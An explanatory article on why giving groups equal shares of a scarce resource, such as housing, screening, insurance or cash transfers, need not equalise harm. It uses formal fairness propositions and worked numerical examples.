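# Allocation parity and outcome parity: why equal rates of receiving a resource may not equalise harm between groups

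## What is being equalised: the resource or what happens afterwards

Allocation parity and outcome parity are two standards for judging how fairly a scarce resource is distributed between groups. Allocation parity holds when every group receives the resource at the same rate, and outcome parity holds when every group has the same rate of good or bad results afterwards. A system can meet one standard and fail the other, because groups often start from different positions and the same help does more for some people than for others. Researchers in computer science, medicine and public policy use the distinction to examine systems such as housing programmes and hospital care.

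Screening rates alone would not reveal the gap in breast cancer deaths between Black and white women in the United States. The American Cancer Society's *Breast Cancer Facts & Figures 2024-2025* (2024) reports that 73% of Black women aged 40 and over had been screened in the past two years, compared with 67% of all women that age. Yet between 2018 and 2022, Black women died of breast cancer at a yearly rate of 26.8 per 100,000, compared with 19.4 for white women. Their death rate was 38% higher, although they develop the disease slightly less often. Malhotra (2026), in *Black Women and Breast Cancer*, puts the difference at 37%. The Society attributes the gap largely to later diagnosis and poorer access to good treatment. Tumour type also matters, because one in five breast cancers in Black women is triple-negative, compared with one in ten in other women. Triple-negative cancers are aggressive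 and lack the markers that targeted drugs act on.

### The basic terms

Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles has a harder limit on supply. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2024 more than 75,000 people there were homeless and the system had 22,266 permanent housing units, most of which already had tenants. The budget is the number of units available to allocate. A group is a set of people who share a trait such as race or sex. The trait is a protected characteristic where the law restricts treating people differently because of it.

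A person's baseline risk is their probability of suffering the harm without the resource. The benefit is how much the resource lowers that probability. If someone has a 60% chance of being homeless two years from now without an offer of housing and a 25% chance with one, the benefit is 35 percentage points. The benefit can also be zero, or negative if the resource makes the harm more likely. Agencies rarely know these quantities, so many rely on a vulnerability score, which is meant to rank people by baseline risk.

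Benefit is hard to measure because each person either gets the flat or does not, and nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the other decision. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) uses estimates of such outcomes from a regional homeless system. Each household has a predicted probability of leaving homelessness successfully under transitional housing, rapid rehousing and emergency shelter. Once a household is assigned to one of these, nobody can directly check the predictions for the other two.

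### Parity as a statement about probabilities

Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, wrote out each kind of parity as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, let G be a person's group, and let A equal 1 if the person receives the resource and 0 if not. Allocation parity between groups g and h is then:

P(A = 1 | G = g) = P(A = 1 | G = h)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each side is the fraction of a group's members who receive the resource, or the group's share served. If a system hands out several resources, the equality must hold for each one.

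The equation is silent on who within a group gets served. As Jo and colleagues point out, an agency could satisfy it while favouring the least vulnerable members of every group, which is the opposite of what most agencies intend. Conditional allocation parity deals with this by comparing people who are alike on some accepted criterion L, such as a vulnerability score:

P(A = 1 | G = g, L = ℓ) = P(A = 1 | G = h, L = ℓ), for every value ℓ

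Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and an agency houses half of the people with a high score and a tenth of those with a low one. If 60 members of group g and 20 members of group h score high, the agency houses 34 people from g and 18 from h. Conditional allocation parity holds because everybody with the same score had the same chance, but allocation parity fails by 16 percentage points. Whether conditional allocation parity holds depends on which criteria count as accepted. Jo and colleagues propose that these could include estimates of how much a person would benefit, as well as how vulnerable the person is.

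For outcomes, let Y(1) be what happens to a person with the resource and Y(0) what happens without it, each equal to 1 if the result is good and 0 if it is bad. Y(A) is the result under the decision actually made. Outcome parity is:

P(Y(A) = 1 | G = g) = P(Y(A) = 1 | G = h)

If two groups have equal rates of good results, they also have equal rates of harm, so either can serve as the measure. Each rate covers every member of the group, including those who received nothing. The outcome gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of harm, in percentage points.

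Outcome parity also has a conditional version, which compares the results of people who are alike on L. Breast cancer again shows the difference. *Equal access, unequal outcomes?* (Hill, Durbha and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies of women treated in the US Military Health System, which covers its members at little or no cost whatever their income. Earlier research had found no racial gap in screening there. The odds of death were still 20% higher for Black patients than for white ones, though without the largest study the confidence interval extends to no difference. In the three of these studies that compared the two groups directly, no statistically significant difference remained once the researchers adjusted for treatment, demographics and tumour characteristics.

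The adjusted comparison helps to locate the cause, but the extra deaths still occur. Jo and colleagues make a similar argument about homelessness, where Black people more often fall into the high-risk categories. Equal results among people with the same score protect only those who share a score. They argue that if the purpose is to repair the effects of discrimination, the overall rates should match. Somebody with a different purpose could reasonably prefer equal results among people with the same score.

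### From recommendation to receipt to outcome

Jo and colleagues describe the Los Angeles process in four steps. A person seeking housing first answers a survey, the VI-SPDAT, which yields a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. A case manager then uses the score to recommend a type of help: permanent supportive housing, which comes with continuing services, or rapid re-housing, which is short-term help with rent. Next, the person receives that help or fails to. Finally there is an outcome, for instance whether he or she returns to homelessness within 24 months. (Johnston and colleagues note that the city's homelessness authority has since revised the survey, and now uses the score to settle who is eligible instead of who comes first.)

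Policymakers control the recommendation but have much less control over receipt, which depends on vacancies and landlords. Caseworkers in Los Angeles have described numerous Black clients who were recommended for housing but never got it because no landlord would take them. An audit of recommendations alone would miss this. Jo and colleagues therefore define a separate check, equalised faithfulness, which requires the probability of receiving something other than what the case manager recommended to be the same in every group. Two groups may have the same overall rate of mismatch even though the most vulnerable members of one are much more likely to miss out than equally vulnerable members of the other, so there is also a conditional version of the check that compares people with similar levels of vulnerability.

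Allocation parity concerns who receives a resource, which is far easier to audit than outcomes. An agency knows on the day whether somebody has moved in, but it may need two years to learn whether the person stayed housed, and often it never finds out. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that staff connect a client with housing, tick the box, and collect little data on whether the placement was any good. The missing follow-up matters in a city where a committee of the homelessness authority found that Black clients received supportive housing at equal or higher rates but still returned to homelessness much more often.

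### Where the distinction comes from

The equation for allocation parity began as a test for classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "reject". Jo and colleagues trace it to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, where it is called statistical parity and requires that each group get the favourable decision at the same rate. The conditional form followed in 2017. Using either form means treating the favourable decision as the benefit itself, which is often reasonable for a job offer because the offer is what the applicant wanted.

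US employment law has a similar test, the four-fifths rule. Regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites the rule in support of a system that learns whom to help as results come in. The paper's fairness measure is each group's allocation rate divided by the overall average. A programme could score perfectly on this measure even if the resource benefited nobody who received it.

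The weakness of equal allocation is clear in medicine, because a test or a bed is only a means to health. In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) separated three things that a hospital might equalise when it uses a predictive model. Equal allocation means that each group receives a resource at the same rate, possibly after adjustment for relevant differences between patients. Equal performance means that the model is as accurate for one group as for another. Equal outcomes means that patients in each group benefit from the model's use. Rajkomar and colleagues rank equal outcomes as the most critical. A hospital can check accuracy and allocation before launch, but they concede that it can be hard to know in advance whether a well-meant system will achieve equal outcomes.

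Their example is a model that decides which patients with chest pain should trigger a call to the cardiac catheterisation team, who thread a tube into the heart's arteries. If doctors in the past sent too few African American women for the procedure, a model trained on their records will repeat the pattern. A hospital could lower the threshold for these women until the team is called at equal rates across groups. Outcomes might still be unequal, because the additional calls could go to women who do not need the procedure, or clinicians who share the old bias could dismiss the alerts. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal outcomes either, because the treatment that follows a correct prediction may work less well in one group.

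Research on fairness in medical AI has mostly focused on the properties of the model. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 papers, of which 435 looked at fairness between groups. Of those, 346 compared the model's performance across groups and 134 compared rates of favourable predictions (some did both). All 467 used retrospective data, so they provide little evidence about what happens to patients once a model influences their care. The four scenarios in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, a framework for hospitals, include an algorithm that passes all the fairness tests on historical data but worsens health inequity, and another that fails them but reduces it.

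Theorists of fair division, who study how to share out indivisible goods, have started to address the same problem. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, observe that the overwhelming majority of work in their field judges the distribution of goods and ignores where people started. They give each person a starting level of welfare and judge fairness by that level plus what the person gains. Their practical example is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs a mobile health programme for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week. ARMMAN wants different demographic groups to be equally engaged with the programme after the calls, rather than to spread the calls proportionally. This means calling the less engaged mothers first.

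*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) develops policies for allocating homelessness resources under fairness constraints on either allocation or outcomes. It includes both because equal allocation may leave existing inequalities in place where a minority is already more vulnerable. Johnston and colleagues presented the results to 13 Los Angeles policymakers, calling the constraints "allocation parity" and "outcome parity". The policymakers disagreed about which to prefer. One was more comfortable with allocation parity because a model for outcome parity has to be trained on records of past decisions about whom to help. Another responded to allocation parity by saying that not everybody needs permanent supportive housing.

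### Four meanings of "worse off"

Arguments about allocation often depend on whether a group is "worse off", but people may use the phrase to make different comparisons. In a hypothetical city, 50% of at-risk families in group A and 20% in group B lost their homes last year. This year the city pays some families' rent, and the rates are 42% and 10%. Rents have risen, so without the payments group A's rate would have been 55%. If the city had spent the same money differently, group A's rate would have been 36%.

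Group A's outcomes are 32 percentage points worse than the other group's. Outcome parity concerns this gap, which a city can measure from ordinary records if it tracks what happens to people.

Group A is also worse off relative to group B than it was last year, when the gap was 30 points, because its rate fell by less than group B's. Rajkomar and colleagues distinguish a weak standard of equal outcomes, under which both groups benefit similarly from a model, from a stronger one, under which both benefit and the gap between them shrinks. Group A's city does not fully meet either standard.

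Group A is 6 points worse off than it would be under another use of the same budget. This cannot be established from records alone, because the other policy never ran and its results have to be estimated. Johnston and colleagues showed their policymakers an estimate that, with supply still limited, each of two algorithmic policies would have raised successful exits from homelessness by 2%, or about 300 clients, over the city's historical practice.

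Group A is 13 points better off than it would be without the resource. Last year's rate is a poor substitute for the rate without the resource, because rents changed between the two years. In medicine, a real comparison with no treatment is seldom available, and the nearest substitute is usually some other form of care. In the largest military study that Hill and colleagues reviewed, 17.3% of Black patients and 14.7% of white patients died. Compared with matched patients in the general US population, however, the Black patients' adjusted risk of death was 37% lower and the white patients' was 22% lower.

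## How baseline risk, share served and benefit produce the gap

A group's rate of harm after an allocation depends on its baseline risk, the share of its members who receive the resource, and how much the resource helps those members. Allocation parity equalises only the share, so harm rates can still differ if the groups differ in baseline risk or benefit.

### The identity

In the notation used above, 1 − Y(0) equals 1 if a person would suffer the harm without the resource and 0 if not. Receiving the resource lowers this number by Y(1) − Y(0), which is the person's benefit. The harm that actually occurs is therefore:

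1 − Y(A) = [1 − Y(0)] − A × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

For somebody who receives nothing, A is 0 and the last term disappears. Averaging over all the members of group g gives:

harm rate of g = r(g) − s(g) × b(g)

Here r(g) is the group's baseline risk, s(g) is its share served, and b(g) is the average benefit among the members who receive the resource. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) give the same identity for a whole population. They point out that under a fixed budget, the results of two ways of choosing recipients can differ only through the average benefit among the people chosen. With two groups, a policy also determines how many units each group gets.

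The identity assumes that each person's outcome depends only on whether that person receives the resource. Rent subsidies could violate this assumption if they pushed up rents for families that don't receive them, since those families' risk would then depend on how many others got help.

Subtracting group h's harm rate from group g's gives the outcome gap:

outcome gap = [r(g) − r(h)] − [s(g) × b(g) − s(h) × b(h)]

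Under allocation parity both groups have the same share, s, and the formula becomes:

outcome gap = [r(g) − r(h)] − s × [b(g) − b(h)]

Suppose group g has a higher baseline risk than group h. Serving equal shares of both groups narrows the gap in harm if g's recipients benefit more than h's, leaves it unchanged if both benefit equally, and widens it if g's recipients benefit less.

### Equal shares in a worked example

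Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Baseline risk is 40% in A and 20% in B, so without the resource 400 people in A and 200 in B would suffer the harm. An agency has 300 units of the resource and gives 150 to randomly chosen people in each group, so the share served is 15% in both.

If the resource lowers each recipient's risk by 10 percentage points, each group's harm rate falls by 15% of 10 points, or 1.5 points. The rates become 38.5% and 18.5%, and the gap is still 20 points.

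A resource that halves risk lowers it from 40% to 20% for a member of A, but only from 20% to 10% for a member of B. If 15% of each group receives the resource, the overall rates of harm fall to 37% in A and 18.5% in B, so the gap narrows from 20 percentage points to 18.5.

If the resource instead lowers a recipient's risk by 5 percentage points in A and 10 in B, the rates of harm are 39.25% and 18.5%. The gap widens to 20.75 points even though the agency served the same share of each group.

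These changes are all small because only 15% of each group receives the resource. Each point of difference in benefit between the groups therefore moves the gap by 0.15 points. Even a resource that removed all risk for its recipients in A and did nothing in B would close only 6 of the 20 points.

### What happens when nearly everybody is eligible

The share served is far larger in a universal programme. *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if two whole groups go from no access to full access, the change in the gap between them equals the difference in their average benefits. The paper studies Medicare, the public health insurance for which most Americans qualify at 65, and uses telephone surveys from 2010 to 2018 to estimate how much outcomes jump at that age.

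At age 65, the proportion of respondents who had been unable to see a doctor in the past year because of the cost fell by 7.0 percentage points among Hispanic respondents and 3.0 among white respondents. This narrowed the gap between them from 17.9 points to about 14. In the South, the proportion fell by 12 points for Hispanic respondents and 3 for white respondents. Elsewhere it fell by about 3 points for both groups, so the gap barely changed. The regional estimates are imprecise (the gap in the South narrowed by 9 points, with a standard error of 4), but they illustrate how the same rule can narrow a gap in one place and leave it largely unchanged in another.

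The Medicare result could reflect a difference in benefit or in share, depending on what counts as the resource. If the resource is eligibility, Hispanic and white people received it at the same rate, and Hispanic people benefited more. But the proportion of people with any insurance rose by about 15 percentage points among Hispanic respondents and 6 among white respondents, because Hispanic people were more likely to have been uninsured. Nationally, the fall in missed visits was a little under half the rise in coverage in both groups. If the resource is insurance, most of the difference could therefore come from the proportion of each group that gained it. The regional figures fit this explanation less well, and Medicare may also have improved the cover of people who were already insured.

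### Does benefit rise with baseline risk?

Medical researchers often assume something like the halving case. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives the example of a treatment that cuts every patient's risk by a quarter. To prevent one bad outcome, doctors would need to treat 20 high-risk patients or 100 typical patients.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern risk magnification and reviews how often it appears in 31 analyses that sorted patients in randomised trials by predicted risk. Thirteen reported that the benefit in percentage points varied with baseline risk while the proportional reduction did not. In another 10, the proportional reduction seemed to vary as well. Five of these found a greater reduction for high-risk patients, three found a proportional benefit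 only in the middle of the risk range, and two found one only among the patients at lowest risk. The remaining eight analyses reported no variation in benefit.

The evidence from social programmes is thinner. Sharma and Wilder reanalysed five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training and small school classes in the United States, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. The estimated benefit mostly rose with baseline risk, but it was flat for job training, and the confidence intervals were wide throughout. Risk magnification is a reasonable starting assumption for an effective medical treatment, but a weaker one for housing or training. A pattern among individuals also may not hold between groups, because two groups may differ in many ways besides their risk.

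A higher-risk group can gain more in percentage points even when the resource prevents a smaller proportion of its harm. In a trial described in *Overview of the Development, Impacts, and Challenges of Live-Attenuated Oral Rotavirus Vaccines*, a vaccine prevented 49.4% of severe rotavirus diarrhoea in Malawi and 76.9% in South Africa during the first year. But because the disease was much more common in Malawi, the vaccine prevented 6.7 severe episodes a year per 100 vaccinated infants there, compared with 4.2 in South Africa. By these figures, vaccinating every infant would cut the difference between the countries from about 8 episodes a year per 100 infants to under 6, but the ratio between their rates would more than double.

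### When equal shares also give equal outcomes

Setting the outcome gap to zero in the formula for equal shares gives the condition under which allocation parity and outcome parity hold together:

r(g) − r(h) = s × [b(g) − b(h)]

This is Proposition 1 of Jo and colleagues, translated into the notation used here. They work with good outcomes, so their signs are reversed, and they use each group's average treatment effect. Equal allocation produces equal outcomes only if the difference in baseline risk equals the share served multiplied by the difference in average benefit. If baseline risks are equal, average benefits must be equal too, unless nobody is served. If baseline risks differ, the higher-risk group must benefit more, by the difference in risk divided by the share served.

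In the example, baseline risk differs by 20 points between the groups. If the resource halves risk, the benefit differs by 10 points, so reaching parity with an equal share would require serving 200% of each group, which is impossible. Serving everyone in both groups would still leave rates of 20% and 10%. If the resource instead lowers everyone's risk by 10 points, the benefit is the same in both groups and no equal share narrows the gap. If it lowers risk less in A than in B, a larger equal share widens the gap.

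If a resource does no harm and recipients are chosen at random, its average benefit in A cannot exceed 40 points, the group's entire baseline risk. The difference in benefit between the groups is therefore at most 40 points, so equal shares could close a 20-point gap only if at least half of each group received the resource. An agency that can serve 15% of people cannot meet both standards in this example.

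### Who receives the resource within each group

Proposition 1 uses the average benefit over a whole group, while the identity uses the average among people who receive the resource. These averages are equal if receipt is unrelated to benefit within the group, as when an agency chooses recipients by lottery. Few agencies do this. Some select people by vulnerability score, and other programmes let people decide whether to take part.

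Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, prove a version of the identity that keeps the group average and adds a correction. Writing m(g) for the average benefit over all of g's members, it becomes:

harm rate of g = r(g) − s(g) × m(g) − C(g)

C(g) is the covariance between receipt and benefit within the group. It is positive if people who would benefit more are more likely to receive the resource, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if recipients are chosen at random.

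Suppose the average benefit is 10 points in both groups, but half the people in A would gain 20 points and the other half nothing. If the agency gives A's 150 units only to people who would gain, A's harm rate falls to 37% instead of 38.5%. With B's recipients still drawn at random, the gap is 18.5 points. If all of A's units go to people who would gain nothing, A's harm rate stays at 40% and the gap is 21.5 points. A calculation from group averages would give a gap of 20 points in both cases. The choice of recipients within each group can create a gap between two groups with the same baseline risk, share served and average benefit.

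Yu and Elwert measured these components for college graduation and income in the United States. They followed 2,008 people born around the early 1960s and compared those whose parents were in the top 40% by income with those whose parents were in the bottom 40%. By their late thirties and early forties, those from poorer families ranked 21 percentiles lower in income on average. Of the richer group, 34% had graduated from college by age 29, compared with 9% of the poorer group. A degree raised a person's income rank by an estimated 11 to 15 percentiles, with no clear difference between the groups.

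Equalising graduation rates would remove only about 15% of the income gap, because a 25-point difference in graduation multiplied by a benefit of 11 to 15 percentiles accounts for roughly 3 of the gap's 21 percentiles. Nearly 90% of the gap would exist if nobody graduated. Selection into graduation narrowed the gap, since graduates in the poorer group tended to be the people who gained most from a degree, while those in the richer group did not. Assigning degrees at random within each group would have widened the gap by around 7%.

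These estimates come from survey records, so they could be wrong if an unmeasured factor affects both graduation and income. Yu and Elwert calculate that such a factor would need to be about three times as strong as people's educational expectations to reduce the estimated role of graduation rates to zero.

How much of a gap is attributed to unequal shares depends on which group's share one imagines changing. Suppose 10% of A and 30% of B receive a resource that lowers a recipient's risk of harm by 5 percentage points in A and 10 in B. It lowers the overall harm rate by 0.5 points in A and 3 points in B, which adds 2.5 points to the gap. Raising A's share to 30% would remove 1 of those points, while lowering B's share to 10% would remove 2. Yu and Elwert raise the disadvantaged group's share to match the other's, which is usually the change policymakers have in mind.

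### Whether any allocation can reach parity

If equal shares cannot produce equal outcomes, unequal ones sometimes can. Proposition 7 of Jo and colleagues concerns when outcome parity is reachable at all, on the assumption that the resource does not make outcomes worse. A group's harm rate is then highest when nobody in it receives the resource and lowest when everybody does. A policy can place the rate anywhere between these limits by changing the share served, so parity is possible when the two groups' ranges overlap. If g has the higher baseline risk, this requires:

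m(g) ≥ r(g) − r(h)

Parity is possible only if the average benefit across the higher-risk group is at least as large as the difference in baseline risk, which is 20 points in the example. A resource that lowers risk for members of A by 5 or 10 points cannot produce parity, however many units there are. One that halves risk produces parity only if every member of A and no member of B receives it, which leaves both groups with a harm rate of 20%.

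That allocation takes 1,000 units, and the agency has 300. Giving all 300 to A would lower its rate to 34% and leave B at 20%, a gap of 14 points. If recipients are chosen at random, the number of units needed to close the gap is the size of the higher-risk group times the difference in baseline risk, divided by the average benefit in that group. Even if the resource removed all of each recipient's risk, A would need 500 units.

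### Parity and total harm

Moving units towards the higher-risk group narrows the gap in every version of the example, but it does not always reduce the number of people harmed. The table compares an equal split with giving all the units to A.

| Effect of the resource | Units to A / B | Harm rate in A | Harm rate in B | Gap (points) | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for everyone | 150 / 150 | 38.5% | 18.5% | 20 | 570 |
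| 10 points for everyone | 300 / 0 | 37% | 20% | 17 | 570 |
| Halves risk | 150 / 150 | 37% | 18.5% | 18.5 | 555 |
| Halves risk | 300 / 0 | 34% | 20% | 14 | 540 |
| 5 points in A, 10 in B | 150 / 150 | 39.25% | 18.5% | 20.75 | 577.5 |
| 5 points in A, 10 in B | 300 / 0 | 38.5% | 20% | 18.5 | 585 |

Moving a unit from B to A lowers total harm only if the new recipient benefits more than the old one would have. In the halving case this is true of every unit, so the allocation with the smallest gap also has the fewest harms. Even so, 15 more people in B suffer the harm than under an equal split, while 30 fewer do in A.

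When the resource works better in B, narrowing the gap conflicts with reducing total harm. Giving all 300 units to A narrows the gap by 2.25 points but results in 7.5 additional harms. An agency that cared only about total harm would give all the units to B, which would reduce the total to 570 harms but widen the gap to 23 points.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong moral reasons to put people with the highest baseline risk first, even though doing so may not produce the greatest total benefit. In the example, the resource lowers the risk of harm by 5 points in A, the higher-risk group, and by 10 points in B. Someone who still favours A must count a harm in A as more than twice as bad as a harm in B.

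Sharma and Wilder made a similar calculation for individuals, working out how much extra weight a policymaker would have to give high-risk people for ranking by baseline risk to do better than ranking by estimated benefit. Where ranking by estimated benefit had an advantage, the policymaker usually had to value the welfare of someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as that of someone at the 25th. In two of the five trials, however, the available data predicted benefit so poorly that ranking by estimated benefit had no advantage.

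## Why serving people by vulnerability score does not equalise outcomes

Giving two groups equal shares of help does not determine who receives it within each group. In a new example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Baseline risk, the probability of harm without help, is 60% in A and 40% in B. A vulnerability score classifies 70% of A and 20% of B as high-risk, and everyone else as low-risk. Help lowers a high-risk person's probability of harm by 50 percentage points and has no effect on low-risk people.

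An agency with 300 units satisfies allocation parity if it gives 150 to low-risk people in each group, although this prevents no harm. It also satisfies allocation parity if it gives 150 to high-risk people in each group. This prevents 150 harms and lowers the harm rates to 52.5% and 32.5%, but the gap between them is still 20 points.

Conditional allocation parity, the remedy Jo and colleagues propose, also needs a rule that people with high scores are served first. Without that rule, an agency could pass the conditional test by serving only low-risk people, at the same rate in both groups. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development asks communities to put the most vulnerable people first. If the agency holds a lottery among all 900 high-risk people, about 233 units go to A and 67 to B. Harm rates fall to 48.3% in A and 36.7% in B, so the gap narrows to 11.7 points, with the same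 150 harms prevented.

### What a perfectly calibrated score leaves out

A score is perfectly calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same baseline risk whatever their group. The score in the example meets this standard if, without help, 72% of high-risk people and 32% of low-risk people in both groups would suffer the harm. A and B then differ in baseline risk only because they have different shares of high-risk people. Treating people with the same score alike does not necessarily remove this difference.

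Proposition 2 of Jo and colleagues gives the condition under which it does. Let s(ℓ) be the share served among people with score ℓ, w(g, ℓ) the fraction of group g with that score, and b(g, ℓ) their average benefit. In the notation used above, a policy based only on the score produces outcome parity if and only if:

Σ s(ℓ) × [w(g, ℓ) × b(g, ℓ) − w(h, ℓ) × b(h, ℓ)] = r(g) − r(h)

The sum is over all scores. The left side is how much more the allocation lowers harm in g than in h, and the right side is the difference in baseline risk. The agency controls only s(ℓ), not how many people in each group have a given score or how much they gain from help.

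Suppose help lowers risk by only 30 percentage points for high-risk people in A, but still by 50 for those in B. Baseline risks are unchanged, so the score is as well calibrated as before. Even if the agency serves every high-risk person, harm rates are 39% in A and 30% in B. Real scores also have errors and racial biases, but this 9-point gap would exist without them, because the score measures only people's risk without help.

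### Adding predicted benefit

An agency could also estimate how much each person would gain. By Proposition 3, for any policy that uses the score alone, there is a policy that uses both the score and this estimate and leaves a gap no larger. In some populations, the gap is strictly smaller.

Half of this result is easy to prove, since an agency can always ignore the estimate. The result does not imply that serving the people who would benefit most first will narrow the gap. The table continues the case where high-risk people gain 30 points in A and 50 in B, and the agency has 300 units.

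| Who comes first among high-risk people | Units to A / B | Harm rate in A | Harm rate in B | Gap (points) | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (lottery) | 233 / 67 | 53% | 36.7% | 16.3 | 103 |
| Those who gain 50 points | 100 / 200 | 57% | 30% | 27 | 130 |
| Those who gain 30 points | 300 / 0 | 51% | 40% | 11 | 90 |

Serving people in order of benefit prevents the most harm, but it leaves a wider gap between the groups than if nobody had received help. Of the three policies, the one with the most equal outcomes starts with the people who gain least. If the benefits were reversed, with 50 points in A and 30 in B, serving people in order of benefit would send all 300 units to A and shrink the gap to 5 points.

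Proposition 4 shows that parity may be out of reach even when the agency knows both risk and benefit. Here ℓ stands for a combination of the two, and the estimates are good enough that people with the same ℓ gain the same amount, b(ℓ), in every group. The condition for parity becomes:

Σ s(ℓ) × b(ℓ) × [w(g, ℓ) − w(h, ℓ)] = r(g) − r(h)

Suppose help lowers the harm rate among high-risk people by 50 percentage points in both groups. Serving all of them would lower A's overall harm rate by 25 points more than B's, because the share of people at high risk is 50 points larger in A. A's baseline harm rate is only 20 points higher than B's, so A would end up better off, with a harm rate of 25% against B's 30%. Serving 80% of high-risk people in each group would instead bring both harm rates to 32%. This would take 720 units, which would go to 56% of A and 16% of B.

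If help adds only 30 points, serving every high-risk person closes 15 of the 20 points. The rate of good outcomes is then 61% in A and 66% in B. Extending help to low-risk people would widen the gap if they benefited, because B has far more of them. With these proportions of high-risk people, no policy that treats people with the same score the same way can reach parity unless help adds at least 40 points.

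### Adding personal features and group membership

In Proposition 5, the agency can also use further information about each person, such as age, health or the last neighbourhood where they lived, but not their group. Again there is always a policy that leaves gaps no larger than before, and in some populations it leaves smaller ones.

The agency already knows each person's risk and benefit, so an extra feature can narrow the gap only if it is more common in one group than in the other, which makes it a partial substitute for group membership. Suppose that help raises a high-risk person's chance of escaping harm by 30 percentage points in both groups, and that 90% of high-risk people in A once lived in a certain district, compared with 40% of those in B. With 300 units, a lottery among all high-risk people leaves a gap of 15 points. If the agency limits the lottery to high-risk people who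 lived in that district, about 266 units go to A instead of 233, and the gap is 13 points. Giving all the units to high-risk people in A would reduce it to 11. Each of these policies prevents 90 harms, so using the feature changes who escapes harm but not how many people do.

Jo and colleagues point out that, with three or more groups, a policy that uses features but has no access to group membership may narrow the gap between two groups while widening the gap between one of them and a third.

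Under Proposition 6, an agency can replace any policy that uses risk, benefit and personal features with one that uses only risk, benefit and group membership, without widening the gaps. Using group membership can also make full parity possible where the score could not. In the 30-point case, the agency could serve all 700 high-risk people in A and 33 of the 200 in B, which would give both groups a harm rate of 39%.

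That policy is hard to defend to the people it excludes. A high-risk person in A is certain to get help, while a person in B with the same risk and expected benefit has a one-in-six chance. Serving all 900 high-risk people would leave A's rate at 39% and lower B's to 34%. If the agency has enough units to serve them all, equalising the two rates helps nobody in A and leaves 167 high-risk people in B without help. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The law also often forbids agencies from using group membership this way.

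Propositions 3, 5 and 6 show only that a policy at least as equal exists. Jo and colleagues do not model the budget explicitly, so a more equal policy may need a different number of units. They also assume that the agency cannot make the help more effective, though in practice doing so would be another way to narrow the gap.

### Serving those at most risk or those who gain most

An agency that matches people to resources by expected benefit instead of vulnerability no longer puts the most vulnerable first, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge. How much this matters depends on whether the people at most risk are also the people who gain most.

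Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured the overlap in a large cash programme in Siaya County, in mostly rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending. Researchers interviewed households in these villages and in comparison villages 9 to 31 months after payments were scheduled to start. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households.

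Haushofer and colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict each household's consumption per person without the transfer, and how much the transfer would raise its total consumption. The model used 16 characteristics recorded beforehand, such as household size and ownership of major assets, and made each prediction without using that household's own results. The researchers then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption (the most deprived) to the half with the largest predicted gains (the most impacted). They repeated the exercise for assets and income.

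Without the transfer, consumption per person in the most deprived half was 45% lower than in the most impacted half. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the most impacted half. The extra gain was smaller for assets and income, at 19% and 18% of the average effect. Household size was by far the strongest predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households were better off to begin with and gained more. Households with young or elderly heads were more likely to be deprived, while households with middle-aged heads were more likely to be among the most impacted.

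An extra dollar matters more to the poor, so a larger gain for a better-off household is not necessarily worth more than a smaller gain for a poorer one. Haushofer and colleagues express a planner's concern for the poor as an attitude to risk, since both depend on how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A planner who cared only about total gains would consider an even chance of $100 or nothing to be worth a certain $50. A planner would choose to help the most deprived half of households over the half that would gain most only if he or she considered that gamble to be worth about $36 or less, when gains are measured in consumption or income, or about $38 or less, when they are measured in assets.

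A planner free to pick any households would choose a mix of more and less deprived ones. At the strongest concern for the poor that Haushofer and colleagues tested, equivalent to valuing the gamble at $33, 64% of the chosen households would still come from outside the most deprived half if the planner judged by consumption, 49% if by assets and 41% if by income. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive.

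Food security was a partial exception. The two halves gained equally on an index based on questions such as how many days family members had skipped meals, but total food consumption rose roughly twice as much in the most impacted half. The index probably reflects food per person, and every household received the same sum regardless of its size.

The programme also produced large gains among neighbouring households that received nothing. These gains would distort the comparison if some kinds of household benefited more than others from their neighbours' payments. Haushofer and colleagues found no strong evidence of that, but their tests were indirect.

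Sharma and Wilder found the reverse of the Kenyan pattern in most of their five trials, where estimated benefit rose with baseline risk. They also found that serving people by risk tends to do more good than allocating at random, so the common practice has some basis. Neither study supports a general rule about whether the neediest gain most, so an agency would have to check whether they do in its own programme.

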